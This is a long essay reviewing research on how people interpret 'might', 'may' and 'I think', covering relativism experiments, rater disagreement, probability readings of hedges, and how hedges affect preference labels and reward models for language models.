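A relativist could accept that people's use of "true" and "no" explains their verdicts on "I think", but keep relativism for "might". Phillips and Mandelkern can't rule this out. They object only that it would be a strange coincidence if two unrelated explanations produced such similar results. The first experiment gives another reason for doubt. If "might" statements were false for better-informed assessors, and people also had the habits that lead them to reject "I think", then "might" should have attracted more verdicts of "false" than "I think", but it attracted fewer. A relativist can answer that "I think" is stronger and so provokes more objections,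 but then relativism explains little of the numbers.

Participants found it about as appropriate for Sally to take back "I think Joe is in Boston" as to take back the "might" statement, so retraction doesn't give relativists a contrast between the two either. MacFarlane's example of the rumour seemed to provide one, because someone who reports a rumour has no reason to say "I was wrong" when it proves false, but people do say that after "I think Joe is in Boston". *Relativism and Retraction*, a later defence of relativism that repeats the rumour example, gives up the claim that speakers must retract, but still holds that contextualists have trouble explaining why they ever do. The results for "I think" make this less of an advantage for relativists, because everyone needs to explain why Sally would take back a true statement about her own belief, and relativism about "might" doesn't explain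 that.

One gap in the evidence could still help relativists. Phillips and Mandelkern didn't test Beddor and Egan's more explicit reply, "No, what she said isn't true", which had made little difference to "probably" when John was asking about antibiotics. If that reply sharply reduced denials of "I don't think", relativists would have the contrast they need. The first experiment suggests it wouldn't, since the question there was explicitly whether "what Sally said was false", but that experiment didn't vary the reason for asking.

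Another reply is that Sally is using "I think" to hedge her answer about Joe, not to report a belief, so the facts about her mind don't settle whether her answer is true. There is good reason to think people use "I think" this way. Lewis, Hacquard and Lidz (2017), in *"Think" Pragmatically*, give the example "I think the stove is still hot", which is a warning about the stove. They use the same point to explain why children under four often reject "John thinks that giraffes have stripes" on the grounds that giraffes don't have stripes. They think the children have trouble telling whether the main point is about John's belief or about giraffes.

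In *Hedging in discourse*, the philosopher Peter van Elswyk offers a rule for when "I think" is a hedge. Someone who makes a plain statement ordinarily signals that they know it to be true, which is why "How do you know?" is a fair challenge. According to van Elswyk, "I think" cancels that signal only when the clause after it answers the question by itself. If someone asks which plant wilted, "I don't know, but I think the monstera wilted" is a good reply. If the question is "Do you think the monstera wilted?", the same reply sounds contradictory, because the speaker's opinion is now the answer.

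Van Elswyk's rule helps explain why people disregard Sally's state of mind, but it doesn't help relativists much, because it applies equally to "might". "I don't know, but the monstera might have wilted" is a good answer to "Which plant wilted?" and a bad one to "Might the monstera have wilted?" If hedging leads people to judge the embedded content of "I think" statements, it could do the same for "might" statements. A relativist could instead say that "I think", used as a hedge, means something like "probably" and is true or false relative to the judge. But on van Elswyk's theory, "I think" can keep its usual meaning and still change what the speaker signals.

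An experimenter could test this by having George first ask "Where do you think Joe is?", so that Sally's belief becomes the answer. If participants then stopped calling "I think Joe is in Boston" false, that would suggest they had been responding to the hedge. To test "might" the same way, George would ask whether Sally's information leaves open the possibility that Joe is in Boston.

### "I think" in a model's answer

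None of these experiments involved a language model, but if raters behave like the participants, replacing "may" with "I think" will not remove their disagreement. A user who asks whether a museum is open on Mondays wants to know about the museum, so "I think it's closed" will come across as a cautious answer to that question. If the museum is in fact open, one rater will mark the answer wrong, and another will accept it because the model had reasonable grounds. Moving the hedge to the end, as in "It's closed, I think", probably won't help either, because van Elswyk finds it very hard to hear "I think" there as anything but a hedge.

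Replacing "might" with "I think" could make raters harsher, since participants were more willing to call a statement false when it began with "I think". Raters could also disagree about whether language models think at all. A rater who doubts that they do might consider "No, you don't" a fair objection to a model that says "I think it's raining", though it would be an odd reply to a person.

Language models that grade answers could have similar trouble. *Belief in the Machine* (2024) reports that models such as GPT-4o often treated a false statement beginning "I believe that" as an error to correct, even though the speaker could sincerely have believed it. Those models are now well out of date, and they were responding to people's beliefs, not grading other models' answers.

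Each of Phillips and Mandelkern's participants judged only one kind of statement, so the results also can't show whether a rater who marks "It may be closed" wrong would mark "I think it's closed" wrong. The averages for the two hedges could be similar even if individuals treat them quite differently. In *Norm Conflicts and Epistemic Modals*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell re-examined the findings of Knobe and Yalcin and of Khoo and Phillips, and found that individual participants varied considerably.

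## Do individuals read "might" in different ways?

An average near the middle of a scale can come from people with no firm opinion or from people with firm but opposing opinions. In the experiment where Fat Tony gave a verdict on Expert B's "might" statement, Knobe and Yalcin reported mean agreement of 4.86 when he called it true and 3.19 when he called it false. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell went back to the answers and found that some participants agreed and others disagreed with each verdict. Khoo and Phillips's participants were also divided over whether one of the two inspectors must be wrong.

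The plots in the reanalysis leave out everyone who chose the neutral 4, so the standard deviations give a better idea of how many people were undecided. If equal numbers of people had chosen each of the seven points, the standard deviation would be 2. For the two ratings of Expert B's statement it was 2.34 and 2.31, so the answers must have been nearer the ends of the scale than if they had been evenly spread. If half the participants chose 1 and half chose 7, the mean would be 4 even though nobody chose it. The ratings of whether Expert B was right to say "I was wrong" also averaged about 4, but their standard deviation was only 1.63, so many people may have been undecided about that.

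Raters can be divided even if individuals don't have different settled readings. Suppose a pool of raters marks answers like "It may be closed on Mondays" wrong 60% of the time. Perhaps 60% of the raters always mark them wrong and the rest never do, or perhaps every rater is unsure and marks them wrong 60% of the time. In both cases, two raters judging the same answer agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Telling the cases apart requires having the same rater judge at least two such answers. Any two verdicts from that rater would always match in the first case, but only 52% of the time in the second.

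Both kinds of disagreement seem to occur when people label whether one sentence follows from another. According to *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022), annotators are sometimes uncertain in the same way but each have to choose a definite label, and sometimes they have different definite readings. An experimenter needs several answers from each person to tell these apart, but Knobe and Yalcin's participants each gave only one.

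### Twelve scenes and three respondents

Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell's first experiment had 540 participants after exclusions, recruited through Mechanical Turk in four English-speaking countries. Each read twelve short scenes. Four contained a plain statement, four a statement with "might", and four a statement beginning "for all we know".

In one scene, Jed is in a coffee shop, waiting for Fred. At 14:10 Jed, who has poor eyesight, sees the outline of a man and says, "That person might be Fred." Participants first said whether Jed was justified in saying this. They then read that at 14:12 Cindy, a security worker watching on a camera, says to herself that the man can't be Fred, because Fred has a scar on his face. Participants then answered three more yes-or-no questions. Was Jed's statement true at 14:10, before they learned about Cindy? Is it true now, at 14:12? Can Jed's statement and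 Cindy's both be true?

| Type of statement | Speaker was justified | True when made | True now | Both can be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75% | 39% | 12% | 17% |
| "Might" | 91% | 71% | 21% | 34% |
| "For all we know" | 89% | 71% | 27% | 41% |

Next, participants returned to one of their "might" scenes and saw how three fictional respondents, John, Robert and Simon, had judged it. Each respondent's answers matched one of the theories, and the other two briefly criticised him. John's critics, for example, asked how he could call the statement true at 14:10 and false at 14:12, and added, "That makes no sense!" Participants said whether they found each criticism compelling and then chose whose work should be approved. Workers on Mechanical Turk depend on such approvals for their pay and reputation, so they had some reason to take the choice seriously.

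Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell sorted participants by these responses using latent class analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of people with similar patterns of answers. A model with three groups fitted best.

| Respondent | True at 14:10? | True at 14:12? | Matching theory | Participants in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | Yes | No | Relativism | 316 (58%) |
| Robert | Yes | Yes | Contextualism | 128 (24%) |
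| Simon | No | No | Objectivism | 96 (18%) |

Participants had three respondents to choose from, and nearly everyone in each group approved the same one, so it isn't surprising that the method found three groups. The answers participants gave before they met John, Robert and Simon are better evidence that the groups differ, and participants mostly went on to approve a respondent who agreed with those answers. The relativist group was 50 percentage points more likely than the objectivist group to call a "might" statement true when made. The contextualist group was 40 points more likely than the relativist group to call it true now, and 48 points more likely to say that both statements could be true.

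The relativist group fit its theory better than the other two groups did. Its rate of calling "might" statements true fell by 85 points between the two times, almost to zero at 14:12. The contextualist group's rate at 14:12 was 40 points higher, which implies that it called the statements true only about half the time, although contextualism predicts that it always would. By the same reasoning, the objectivist group called more than a third of the "might" statements true when they were made, although objectivism predicts none. About a third of the people in each of these two groups also accepted the criticism of the respondent they approved. Many participants labelled contextualist or objectivist therefore seem to have favoured that theory without applying it consistently.

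The experiment also tested Khoo and Phillips's suspicion that people call a "might" statement true merely because the speaker was justified in making it. It did this using plain statements such as "That person is Fred", which can be justified but false. In every group, participants were between 45 and 56 points more likely to call plain statements justified than to call them true when made. They could evidently distinguish truth from justification, so the groups don't differ merely because some people confuse the two.

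### Taking it back, a week later

A week later, 438 of the participants judged eighteen new scenes about retraction. In one, a defence lawyer says that blood found at a crime scene might have been planted, and a forensic test then rules this out. The lawyer accepts the result but insists that the statement was true at the time and refuses to take it back. Participants decided whether the lawyer should have said, "Oh, then I guess I was wrong."

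Asked whether a speaker must retract a "might" statement, relativists and objectivists should both say yes, and contextualists should say no. In fact, the relativist group showed no strong preference. The objectivist group was the most inclined to demand retraction. Among people who had never studied logic, it did so by 22 points more than the relativist group and 42 more than the contextualist group. All three groups demanded retraction more often for plain statements than for "might" statements, except that objectivists who had studied logic treated the two almost alike.

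Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell expected training in logic to make people more consistent with whichever view they held, but it did so only for objectivists. Contextualists with training followed their theory less closely than those without it, because they were more inclined to demand retraction. About 27% of the participants in this session had studied logic, so the result for trained objectivists rests on only about twenty people, assuming objectivists were as likely as others to have studied logic and to return after a week.

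The second experiment, with 207 new participants, put two days between the statement and the discovery. It also made the comparison phrase more explicit, as in "As of Monday, for all we know". One group judged whether the speaker should have taken the statement back. The other estimated what most participants would say and how likely the speaker was to be criticised for refusing. On all three measures, people thought retraction mattered more for plain statements than for hedged ones, but no more for "might" than for "for all we know". Training in logic made no general difference this time, but the experiment didn't identify which participants were objectivists, so it couldn't show whether training affects them in particular.

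Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell take these results as evidence against MacFarlane's retraction rule. They suggest that people see "might" statements as hedged assertions, which commit the speaker to less. But the lawyer's refusal may have been too easy for the relativist group to accept, because the lawyer claims that the statement was true at the time, and the group had already said the same about Jed's statement and others like it. They would have had a reason to object if the lawyer had insisted that the statement was still true.

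### Did the task create the groups?

Before choosing between the respondents, participants read that "Robert, John, and Simon cannot all be right!" The three contradict one another if "might" has a single meaning, but Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell designed the experiment to test whether it does, and they end up doubting it. If people use the word in different ways, each respondent could be right about the statement as he understood it. Participants had no way to say this or that they were unsure. Having to choose therefore makes their opinions look more settled than they may have been, although it can't explain the answers they had given earlier.

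The label "relativist" is also questionable. Under MacFarlane's truth condition, only the assessor's present information counts. Someone who has just learned that the man isn't Fred should therefore say that Jed's statement was false at 14:10 as well, which is Simon's answer. John's answer requires an assessor to set the new information aside when thinking about 14:10 and use it again when thinking about 14:12. Flexible relativism allows this, and the question's wording encouraged it by starting with "Before learning about the continuation". But some people counted as objectivists may be stricter relativists than those in the relativist group. That would explain why the objectivist group came closest to following MacFarlane's retraction rule.

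The answers about plain statements give another reason for caution. In 39% of them, participants said the statement was true when made, although "That person is Fred" was false all along and no theory predicts otherwise. After the discovery, only 12% of answers still called the plain statements true. That is a drop of 27 points, compared with 50 points for "might". Perhaps the ambiguity in "true" that Marques warns about led some participants to take "true at 14:10" as "true as far as anyone could tell". If this reading contributed equally to both drops, it would explain about half of the shift that Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell present as evidence for relativism, and the other half would still need explaining.

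### "For all we know"

Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell included "for all we know" as a comparison on which the theories agree. If Jed says "For all we know, that person is Fred", he is talking about what he and Heth know at 14:10, and nothing Cindy knows can make his statement false. Cindy is only talking to herself, so Heth and Jed know no more at 14:12 than at 14:10. All three theories therefore predict that people will call the statement true at both times, but only contextualists should treat "might" in the same way.

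Every group treated "might" and "for all we know" much alike, and the groups disagreed about "for all we know" almost as sharply as about "might". The relativist group was 46 points less likely than the contextualist group to call "for all we know" statements true at 14:12. The objectivist group was 44 points less likely than the relativist group to call them true at 14:10. Pilot studies gave the same result.

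This would be strange if the groups reflected different meanings of "might", because the second phrase specifies whose knowledge it concerns. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell suggest that participants who saw both expressions in turn came to treat them as interchangeable. An experimenter could test this by showing each participant only one expression. Until someone does, the results are weak evidence that the groups differ over what "might" means.

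A habit of judging the embedded content would explain the objectivist group better. Someone who ignores the hedge and judges only whether the man is Fred will say that both kinds of statement were false all along. But the habit can't be the whole explanation. Objectivists without training in logic were less inclined to demand retraction for "might" statements than for plain ones, so they had noticed the hedge. The habit doesn't explain the relativist group at all, since those participants usually said the hedged statements were true when made.

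The relativist group may instead have understood "Is it true now?" as asking whether someone who knew about Cindy could truthfully say the same sentence at 14:12. Such a person couldn't truthfully say "That person might be Fred" or "For all we know, that person is Fred", and a contextualist would agree. Marques gives a similar example with the word "big". At three, Dylan tells his grandmother that her house is big, and at sixteen he finds it small. He can say "I guess I was wrong" or that the house was big for him then. He couldn't truthfully call it big now, but it doesn't follow that what he said at three was false. This reading of the question explains why the answers for "for all we know" resembled those for "might", and it seems the most likely source of much of the relativist pattern.

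### How stable are such differences?

People can read a word consistently even when others read it differently. In *Some Differences in Some*, Heyman and Schaeken (2015) had Belgian students judge twenty sentences such as "Some oaks are trees", which resemble Noveck's sentence about giraffes. Of the 130 students they analysed, 45% nearly always said "false", 34% nearly always said "true", and 21% gave mixed answers. Unlike the choice between John, Robert and Simon, this method could identify people with no settled reading.

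The shares changed considerably when Heyman and Schaeken gave the same sentences to 302 other first-year psychology students at the same university. This time, 71% consistently said "false", 18% consistently said "true", and 12% were inconsistent. Neither working memory nor personality reliably predicted a student's group. Since the shares differed this much between two such similar samples, there is no reason to expect a pool of raters to split 58%, 24% and 18%.

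Heyman and Schaeken also considered whether some students had ignored "some" and judged only whether oaks are trees. Students who consistently answered "true" were faster on these sentences, which fits that explanation. But skipping a word should also have made them faster on the ordinary control sentences, and they weren't. Researchers could run the same check on raters who seem to ignore "may" by timing them on hedged statements whose underlying claim is true as well as on those whose claim is false.

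All twenty judgements came from a single sitting, so they don't show whether people keep the same readings over time. Skovgaard-Olsen and Cantwell tested the same people twice, but the second session concerned retraction and didn't repeat the choice between the three respondents. The objectivist group still differed from the others a week later, which suggests that readings are somewhat stable, at least in that group.

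Research on labelling indirectly supports the idea that individuals read "might" differently. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020) recounts a study by Pavlick and Kwiatkowski in which 50 people judged whether one sentence followed from another, and their disagreements were reproducible. The disagreements therefore weren't just noise, but a group of people who were each unsure could also produce the same split repeatedly. *Towards More Robust Natural Language Understanding* (2021) describes a result from Gantt and colleagues that is more informative about individuals. Their model predicted labels for the same kind of task better when it was given each annotator's identity. This information would hardly help unless annotators differed from one another in consistent ways.

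None of these studies looked at ratings of model outputs, so the claim that raters differ consistently in how they read hedges is an inference. If they do, some disagreement about "It may be closed on Mondays" will persist even when everyone works carefully. Rereading the sentence won't change the verdict of a rater who always asks whether the museum is closed, or of one who always asks what the model could have known. Collecting a thousand labels instead of ten would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't reduce it.

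Even stable differences between raters may not be permanent. If raters understand the question differently, a clearer question could reduce their disagreement, but a difference over what "may" means would be harder to remove. To tell which kind of difference they have, developers could give the same raters a set of hedged answers twice, a few weeks apart, and change the question for half of the answers the second time. Raters who kept their verdicts under the old question but changed them under the new one would have been disagreeing about the task.

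## How much likelihood do readers hear in "might" and "may"?

Two raters can agree on the question, whose information counts and what the model knew, and still disagree about "It may be closed on Mondays" because "may" sounds stronger to one of them. On the usual truth condition, the sentence is true as long as the relevant information doesn't rule out closure, so a 1% chance is enough. But readers expect speakers to be informative, so they normally infer that the chance of closure is high enough to be worth knowing about, though the sentence doesn't specify how high that is.

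In a paper earlier than the one on assertion, Rudin argues that "might" means only that the chance is above zero, and that hearers infer the chance is high enough to be relevant. Suppose one person says that Paul might come to the party, and another replies, "Yeah, he might, but it's extremely unlikely." The reply cancels the inference without sounding contradictory, so a substantial chance can't be part of what "might" means. The philosopher Malte Willer gives "might" a stronger meaning, that the speaker takes the possibility seriously. A rater who thinks the chance of closure was negligible could call the museum answer false on Willer's account, but only misleading on Rudin's.

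### Is "may" stronger than "might"?

The linguists Crespo, Karawani and Veltman have proposed that "might" and "may" differ in meaning. On their theory, "might" has its usual truth condition, while "may p" is true only if p holds in one of the most likely possibilities that the speaker's knowledge leaves open. In a model's output, "may be closed" would then be a stronger claim than "might be closed".

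Karawani and Waldon, in *May or Might?*, tested this with ten sentences adapted from a corpus of American English. They wrote four versions of each, as in "Confounding factors may/might/could/must have skewed the results of the doctors' study". Sixty-one Mechanical Turk workers gave 600 responses, using sliders from 0% to 100% to rate how likely the speaker thought the content was and how certain the speaker was of it.

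| Word | Mean likelihood | Mean certainty |
|---|---|---|
| May | 60.2 | 54.7 |
| Might | 54.8 | 46.7 |
| Could | 55.0 | 46.3 |
| Must | 79.0 | 75.5 |

"May" scored about 5 points higher than "might" for likelihood and 8 points higher for certainty, and both differences were statistically significant. "Might" and "could" did not differ.

Karawani and Waldon did not find this difference when they tested for its effects in conversation. They had 240 people each rate the naturalness of one reply on a seven-point scale. If "may" meant a likely possibility, "Yeah, it may be, but it's extremely unlikely" should sound worse than the same reply with "might", but the average ratings were 5.72 for "may" and 5.62 for "might". In a third experiment, "must be, but may not be" sounded no more contradictory than "must be, but might not be".

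Karawani and Waldon suggest that the distinction between "might" and "may" could be fading as "may" becomes rarer in speech, or that it depends on the audience. Native speakers they consulted thought a doctor who told colleagues "This might be cancer" sounded less sure than one who said "may". When the doctor was talking to the patient's family, they thought "might" sounded gentler but no less certain. By analogy, raters could disagree about whether a model's "might" expresses doubt or tact.

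### What numbers do people give?

The difference between "might" and "may" is small compared with the differences between readers. In *CAPphrase*, Kucharski (2026) ran an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage likelihood for each of 19 phrases. In *Tidy Tuesday*, Thimons (2026) summarised the answers of 5,174 of them, and the table shows five of the phrases.

| Phrase | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Range of the middle 80% of answers |
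|---|---|---|---|---|
| May happen | 40% | 41.9% | 17.0 | 20–60% |
| Might happen | 40% | 40.0% | 17.7 | 15–60% |
| Could happen | 40% | 39.7% | 18.2 | 15–60% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 57.0% | 20.5 | 25–80% |
| Likely | 75% | 72.6% | 10.3 | 60–85% |

The median answer is the same for "may", "might" and "could", and people disagree about all three much more than about "likely". If the answers followed a bell curve, two people picked at random would differ by about 19 points on average over "may happen" and about 12 over "likely".

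The quiz also asked people which of two phrases conveyed a higher probability. In a post on the results, *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, Kucharski reports that people split almost evenly between "could happen" and "might happen". *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), an analysis of the same data written by the AI model Claude, found that "may" ranked slightly above both in these choices, as it had on Karawani and Waldon's sliders. But when someone's own percentages for two phrases were less than five points apart, their choice between the phrases contradicted those percentages about a quarter of the time. So some of the spread probably comes from people having only a rough idea of what a phrase conveys.

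Averages seem to be more stable. According to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), a 1967 study found a mean of 72% for "likely", almost exactly the quiz's figure. "Possible" is close to "may" on average, but *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%.

"Might" averaged 55% on Karawani and Waldon's sliders but only 40% in the quiz. One likely reason is that the quiz phrases weren't about anything in particular, while the slider sentences described plausible events. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* reviews evidence that people hear the same expression as a higher probability when the event is more common or, if two events are equally common, for the more serious one. "This mushroom may be poisonous" could therefore sound more likely than "This mushroom may be bitter", even if poisonous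 and bitter mushrooms are equally common.

This matters for the museum answer because raters have different ideas of how often museums close on Mondays. A rater who thinks most do may hear "It may be closed on Mondays" as a fairly strong warning, while one who has never come across a Monday closure may hear it as a remote possibility.

### One hedge, two verdicts

The range for "may happen" is wide enough for raters to reach opposite verdicts on the same sentence. Suppose a model writes of a museum, "It may be closed on Mondays," and its only evidence is that a quarter of the city's museums close on Mondays, which supports a 25% chance. A rater who reads the sentence as a 20% chance of closure would find it about right, while one who reads it as 60% would think it overstates the chance.

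The first rater finds the hedge apt because the likelihood they hear in it is only 5 percentage points too low. The second finds it misleading because the likelihood they hear is 35 points too high. A user who heard it the second way would probably choose another day, even though there was a 75% chance that the museum would be open. Both raters agree that the possibility claim was true, because they accept that the model's information didn't rule out the museum being closed.

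The second rater is not simply stricter than the first. If the evidence had supported 55%, the second rater would have found the same words appropriate, and the first would have complained that they understated the risk. If the model had written "There's about a one in four chance that it's closed", the raters would have had no reason to disagree about the likelihood it expressed.

### Possible, probable or unknown?

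Researchers have found similar differences by asking people to label events in text rather than give percentages. In *Did It Happen?*, de Marneffe, Manning and Potts (2012) used 642 sentences from FactBank, a collection of news reports. FactBank's original annotators had labelled events by the wording alone, so a word like "could" always led to the label "possible". De Marneffe and colleagues instead asked 177 Mechanical Turk workers whether they thought each event had happened or would happen, and collected ten labels per sentence. Workers could call an event certain, probable or possible, give the corresponding negative answers, or choose "unknown".

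The label "unknown" fits a reader who takes "may" literally, as leaving the matter open. "Possible" suggests that the reader found some reason in the sentence to expect the event, and "probable" suggests a stronger reason. The table shows how ten workers labelled each of six events.

| Event as described in the sentence | Possible | Probable | Certain | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's plans "may have been overly optimistic" | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
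| Fees paid to lawyers "may be seized" | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| The number of prisoners "may have climbed above 8,000" | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A theme park "may feature" several themed areas | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| People who cannot leave "could become hostages" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Iraq "could start hostilities" with Israel | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 |

Of the 40 labels for the four "may" sentences, 20 were "possible", 18 were "probable" and only one was "unknown". Nearly everyone inferred some degree of likelihood from "may", but they disagreed about how much. In the sentence about Iraq, which uses "could", workers were divided between "possible" and "unknown". De Marneffe and colleagues chose these sentences as illustrations, so the proportions may not be typical. Across all the sentences with "can", "could", "may" or "might", "possible" was the most common of the positive labels, but workers also chose the others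 fairly often.

Many of the disagreements were about how confident to be, not whether the event happened. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two annotators, was 0.53 with all seven labels and 0.66 when de Marneffe and colleagues merged them into positive, negative and unknown. For a quarter of the sentences, two labels each received at least three of the ten votes, and de Marneffe and colleagues conclude that such sentences have no single correct label. Workers saw each sentence without the rest of the article, which probably made some harder to judge, but raters of model outputs often have little context either.

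### How people hear models' hedges

None of the participants described so far judged a model's answer. Early work on models mostly tested whether they understood expressions of uncertainty as people do. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how likely Maria thought this was. The 14 expressions included "possible" and "likely" but not "may" or "might". Participants answered in steps of five points, and the most common answer for an expression drew only 28% of responses on average.

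Belem and colleagues then used statements that people could recognise as true or false, such as "the nearest planet to the sun is Mars". People's answers matched the original readings about as closely as before. Whether the statements were true had more effect on ten language models, including GPT-4. The six that had matched people best gave answers 7 points lower on average when the statement was false, and for "possible" the difference was 49.5 points. These models are now out of date, but the result suggests a risk with automatic graders. A grader with information that the museum is open could interpret "It's possible that it's closed" as a weaker claim than a person would, and so miss a hedge that overstates the chance.

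More recent studies have asked people about hedges that models wrote. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* had Mechanical Turk workers score 10,000 answers for confidence from 0 to 100, with five workers per answer. To build a benchmark, the researchers calculated an average score for each level of confidence from workers who had reliably followed the instructions, then discarded every score more than one standard deviation from that average. This left 12,762 of the 50,000 scores, about a quarter. If everyone's scores had followed the same bell curve as the reliable workers', about two thirds would have remained.

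Some of the discarded scores were plainly careless, such as scores of 100 for responses in which the model had declined to answer. But the filter would also have removed careful readers who heard a hedge as stronger than most people do. The benchmark therefore gives a better idea of the typical reading than of how much readers differ.

Averages have the same limitation when developers use them in training. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) matches models' confidence to hedges using people's average readings of 35 expressions. A model that learned these matches perfectly would choose the right word for an average reader but could still mislead the rater who takes "may" to mean 60%.

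Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked readers for ranges instead of single numbers. Native speakers of seven languages read 80 hedged answers in their own language, written by a model in response to multiple-choice questions. For each answer, they gave the lowest and highest chance of being correct that the AI seemed to be expressing. The average range in English was 39% to 61%.

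Italian and Hindi speakers heard more confidence in the most tentative answers than speakers of the other languages did, while Japanese speakers heard less in the most confident ones. However, the model wrote the answers separately in each language, so the words themselves may have differed in strength. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that models hedge more in Japanese than in English.

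The ranges that Terranova and colleagues collected for each answer mostly overlapped, but for 11% of the answers they fell into two separate groups. In most of the English splits, one person disagreed with everyone else. The exceptions, where at least two people were in the smaller group, included "I guess d" and "There's a chance this is correct". Japanese had the highest proportion of split answers, at 25%, including one that meant roughly "I can't assert it, but it may be a."

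These figures probably understate the disagreement, because Terranova and colleagues excluded raters who failed checks such as keeping the top of the range at or below 60% for a low-certainty answer. That rule removes inattentive raters, but it could also remove someone who hears tentative wording as fairly confident. When two raters' ranges don't overlap, the same hedge can't seem accurate to both of them, whatever the evidence about the museum.

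## What do hedges do to preference labels?

A preference label doesn't record whether a hedge influenced the rater's choice, so researchers have looked for an effect across many labels by counting hedges in the chosen and rejected answers. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) made an early count in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They collected phrases from GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models' answers to exam questions, wrote search patterns to find them, and revised the patterns over six rounds until more than 90% of a hand-checked sample was correct. The resulting list had 76 "strengtheners", such as "I'm 100% certain", and 105 "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure, maybe".

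They then examined four preference datasets used to train a reward model from the open-source project OpenAssistant. They tested the reward model by having it score answers, worded in 30 different ways, to questions about capital cities. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw only the opening words of such answers and said whether they would rely on the answer or look it up.

| Wording | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers | Mean reward score | People would rely on it |
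|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | – | – | 4.03 | 86% |
| With a strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 0.82 | 89% |
| With a weakener | 4.47% | 5.02% | −1.86 | 10% |

Raters chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected answers, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than towards certainty.

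The bias in the labels is small. Raters rejected texts with a weakener about 53% of the time (5.02 out of 9.49) and texts with a strengthener 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. One of the datasets is called Synthetic Instruct GPT Pairwise, so some of the labels may not have come from people. The search patterns were designed for answers to exam questions, and Zhou and colleagues warn that other kinds of text may need different ones.

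### What a reward score means

The gap between the reward scores looks much larger. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers one to the other. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The difference is the log-odds of the preference, ln(P / (1 − P)). Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' labels as probable as possible.

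Plain answers scored 5.89 more than weakened ones on average. By this formula, a rater would prefer the plain answer 99.7% of the time, although the labels showed only a slight tendency in that direction. Part of the reason must be that the capital-city answers contained little except the hedge and a name, whereas a weakener in the preference data could be one phrase in a long answer that raters judged on other grounds. The reward model may also have turned a slight tendency into a strict rule. Its scores don't simply track how much people would trust an answer, because plain answers scored far above strengthened ones, but people relied on both about equally.

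### Assertive answers and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, looked at whether tone affects judgements of fact. They gave five models hidden instructions to answer either in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or authoritatively. Crowdworkers, who were told to check Wikipedia or Google, marked whether each answer contained a factual error. Hosking and colleagues then carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out refusals.

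| Instruction to the model | Errors marked by crowdworkers | Errors marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The cautious answers appear least accurate when crowdworkers mark them and most accurate when the researchers do. Perhaps a confident tone discourages checking. A rater may accept "It's closed on Mondays" without looking it up, whereas "It may be closed on Mondays" might prompt them to check.

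Quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though good answers may simply seem more assertive. But the cautious instruction changed more than the tone. It raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and the remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model replied that it didn't know much about that and explained ordinary gin. A rater who didn't mind the hedge could still reject this answer for explaining the wrong drink.

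### Newer preference data

More recent studies use language models instead of lists of phrases to find traits in answers. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used 10,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers. A language model decided which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, and the paper compared these decisions with the votes. Its measure, which runs from −1 to 1, multiplies Cohen's kappa by the share of pairs in which the trait distinguished the two answers.

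Making more confident statements scored 0.10 and acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05, compared with 0.17 for structured formatting. Each score multiplies how often a trait is relevant to a pair of responses by how strongly raters favor or disfavor it, so −0.05 could reflect a faint dislike of uncertainty in nearly every pair or a strong dislike in a tenth of them.

The effect also depends on the dataset. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a program to find how the answers in each pair differed, then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, controlling for length.

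| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" data) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| PRISM (conversations on values and controversies) | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's circumstances | +1 point |

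An answer can be confident without taking sides, for example by setting out both positions on abortion in plain sentences. This may explain why PRISM seems to contradict the other datasets and Findeis and colleagues' finding that PRISM raters favoured confident statements. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers where they could, so their results have little bearing on questions like the museum's opening hours.

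### What were the raters objecting to?

These studies of preference data all report correlations, which several different objections could produce. For example, raters who reject "It may be closed on Mondays" in favour of a plain answer could be doing so for different reasons.

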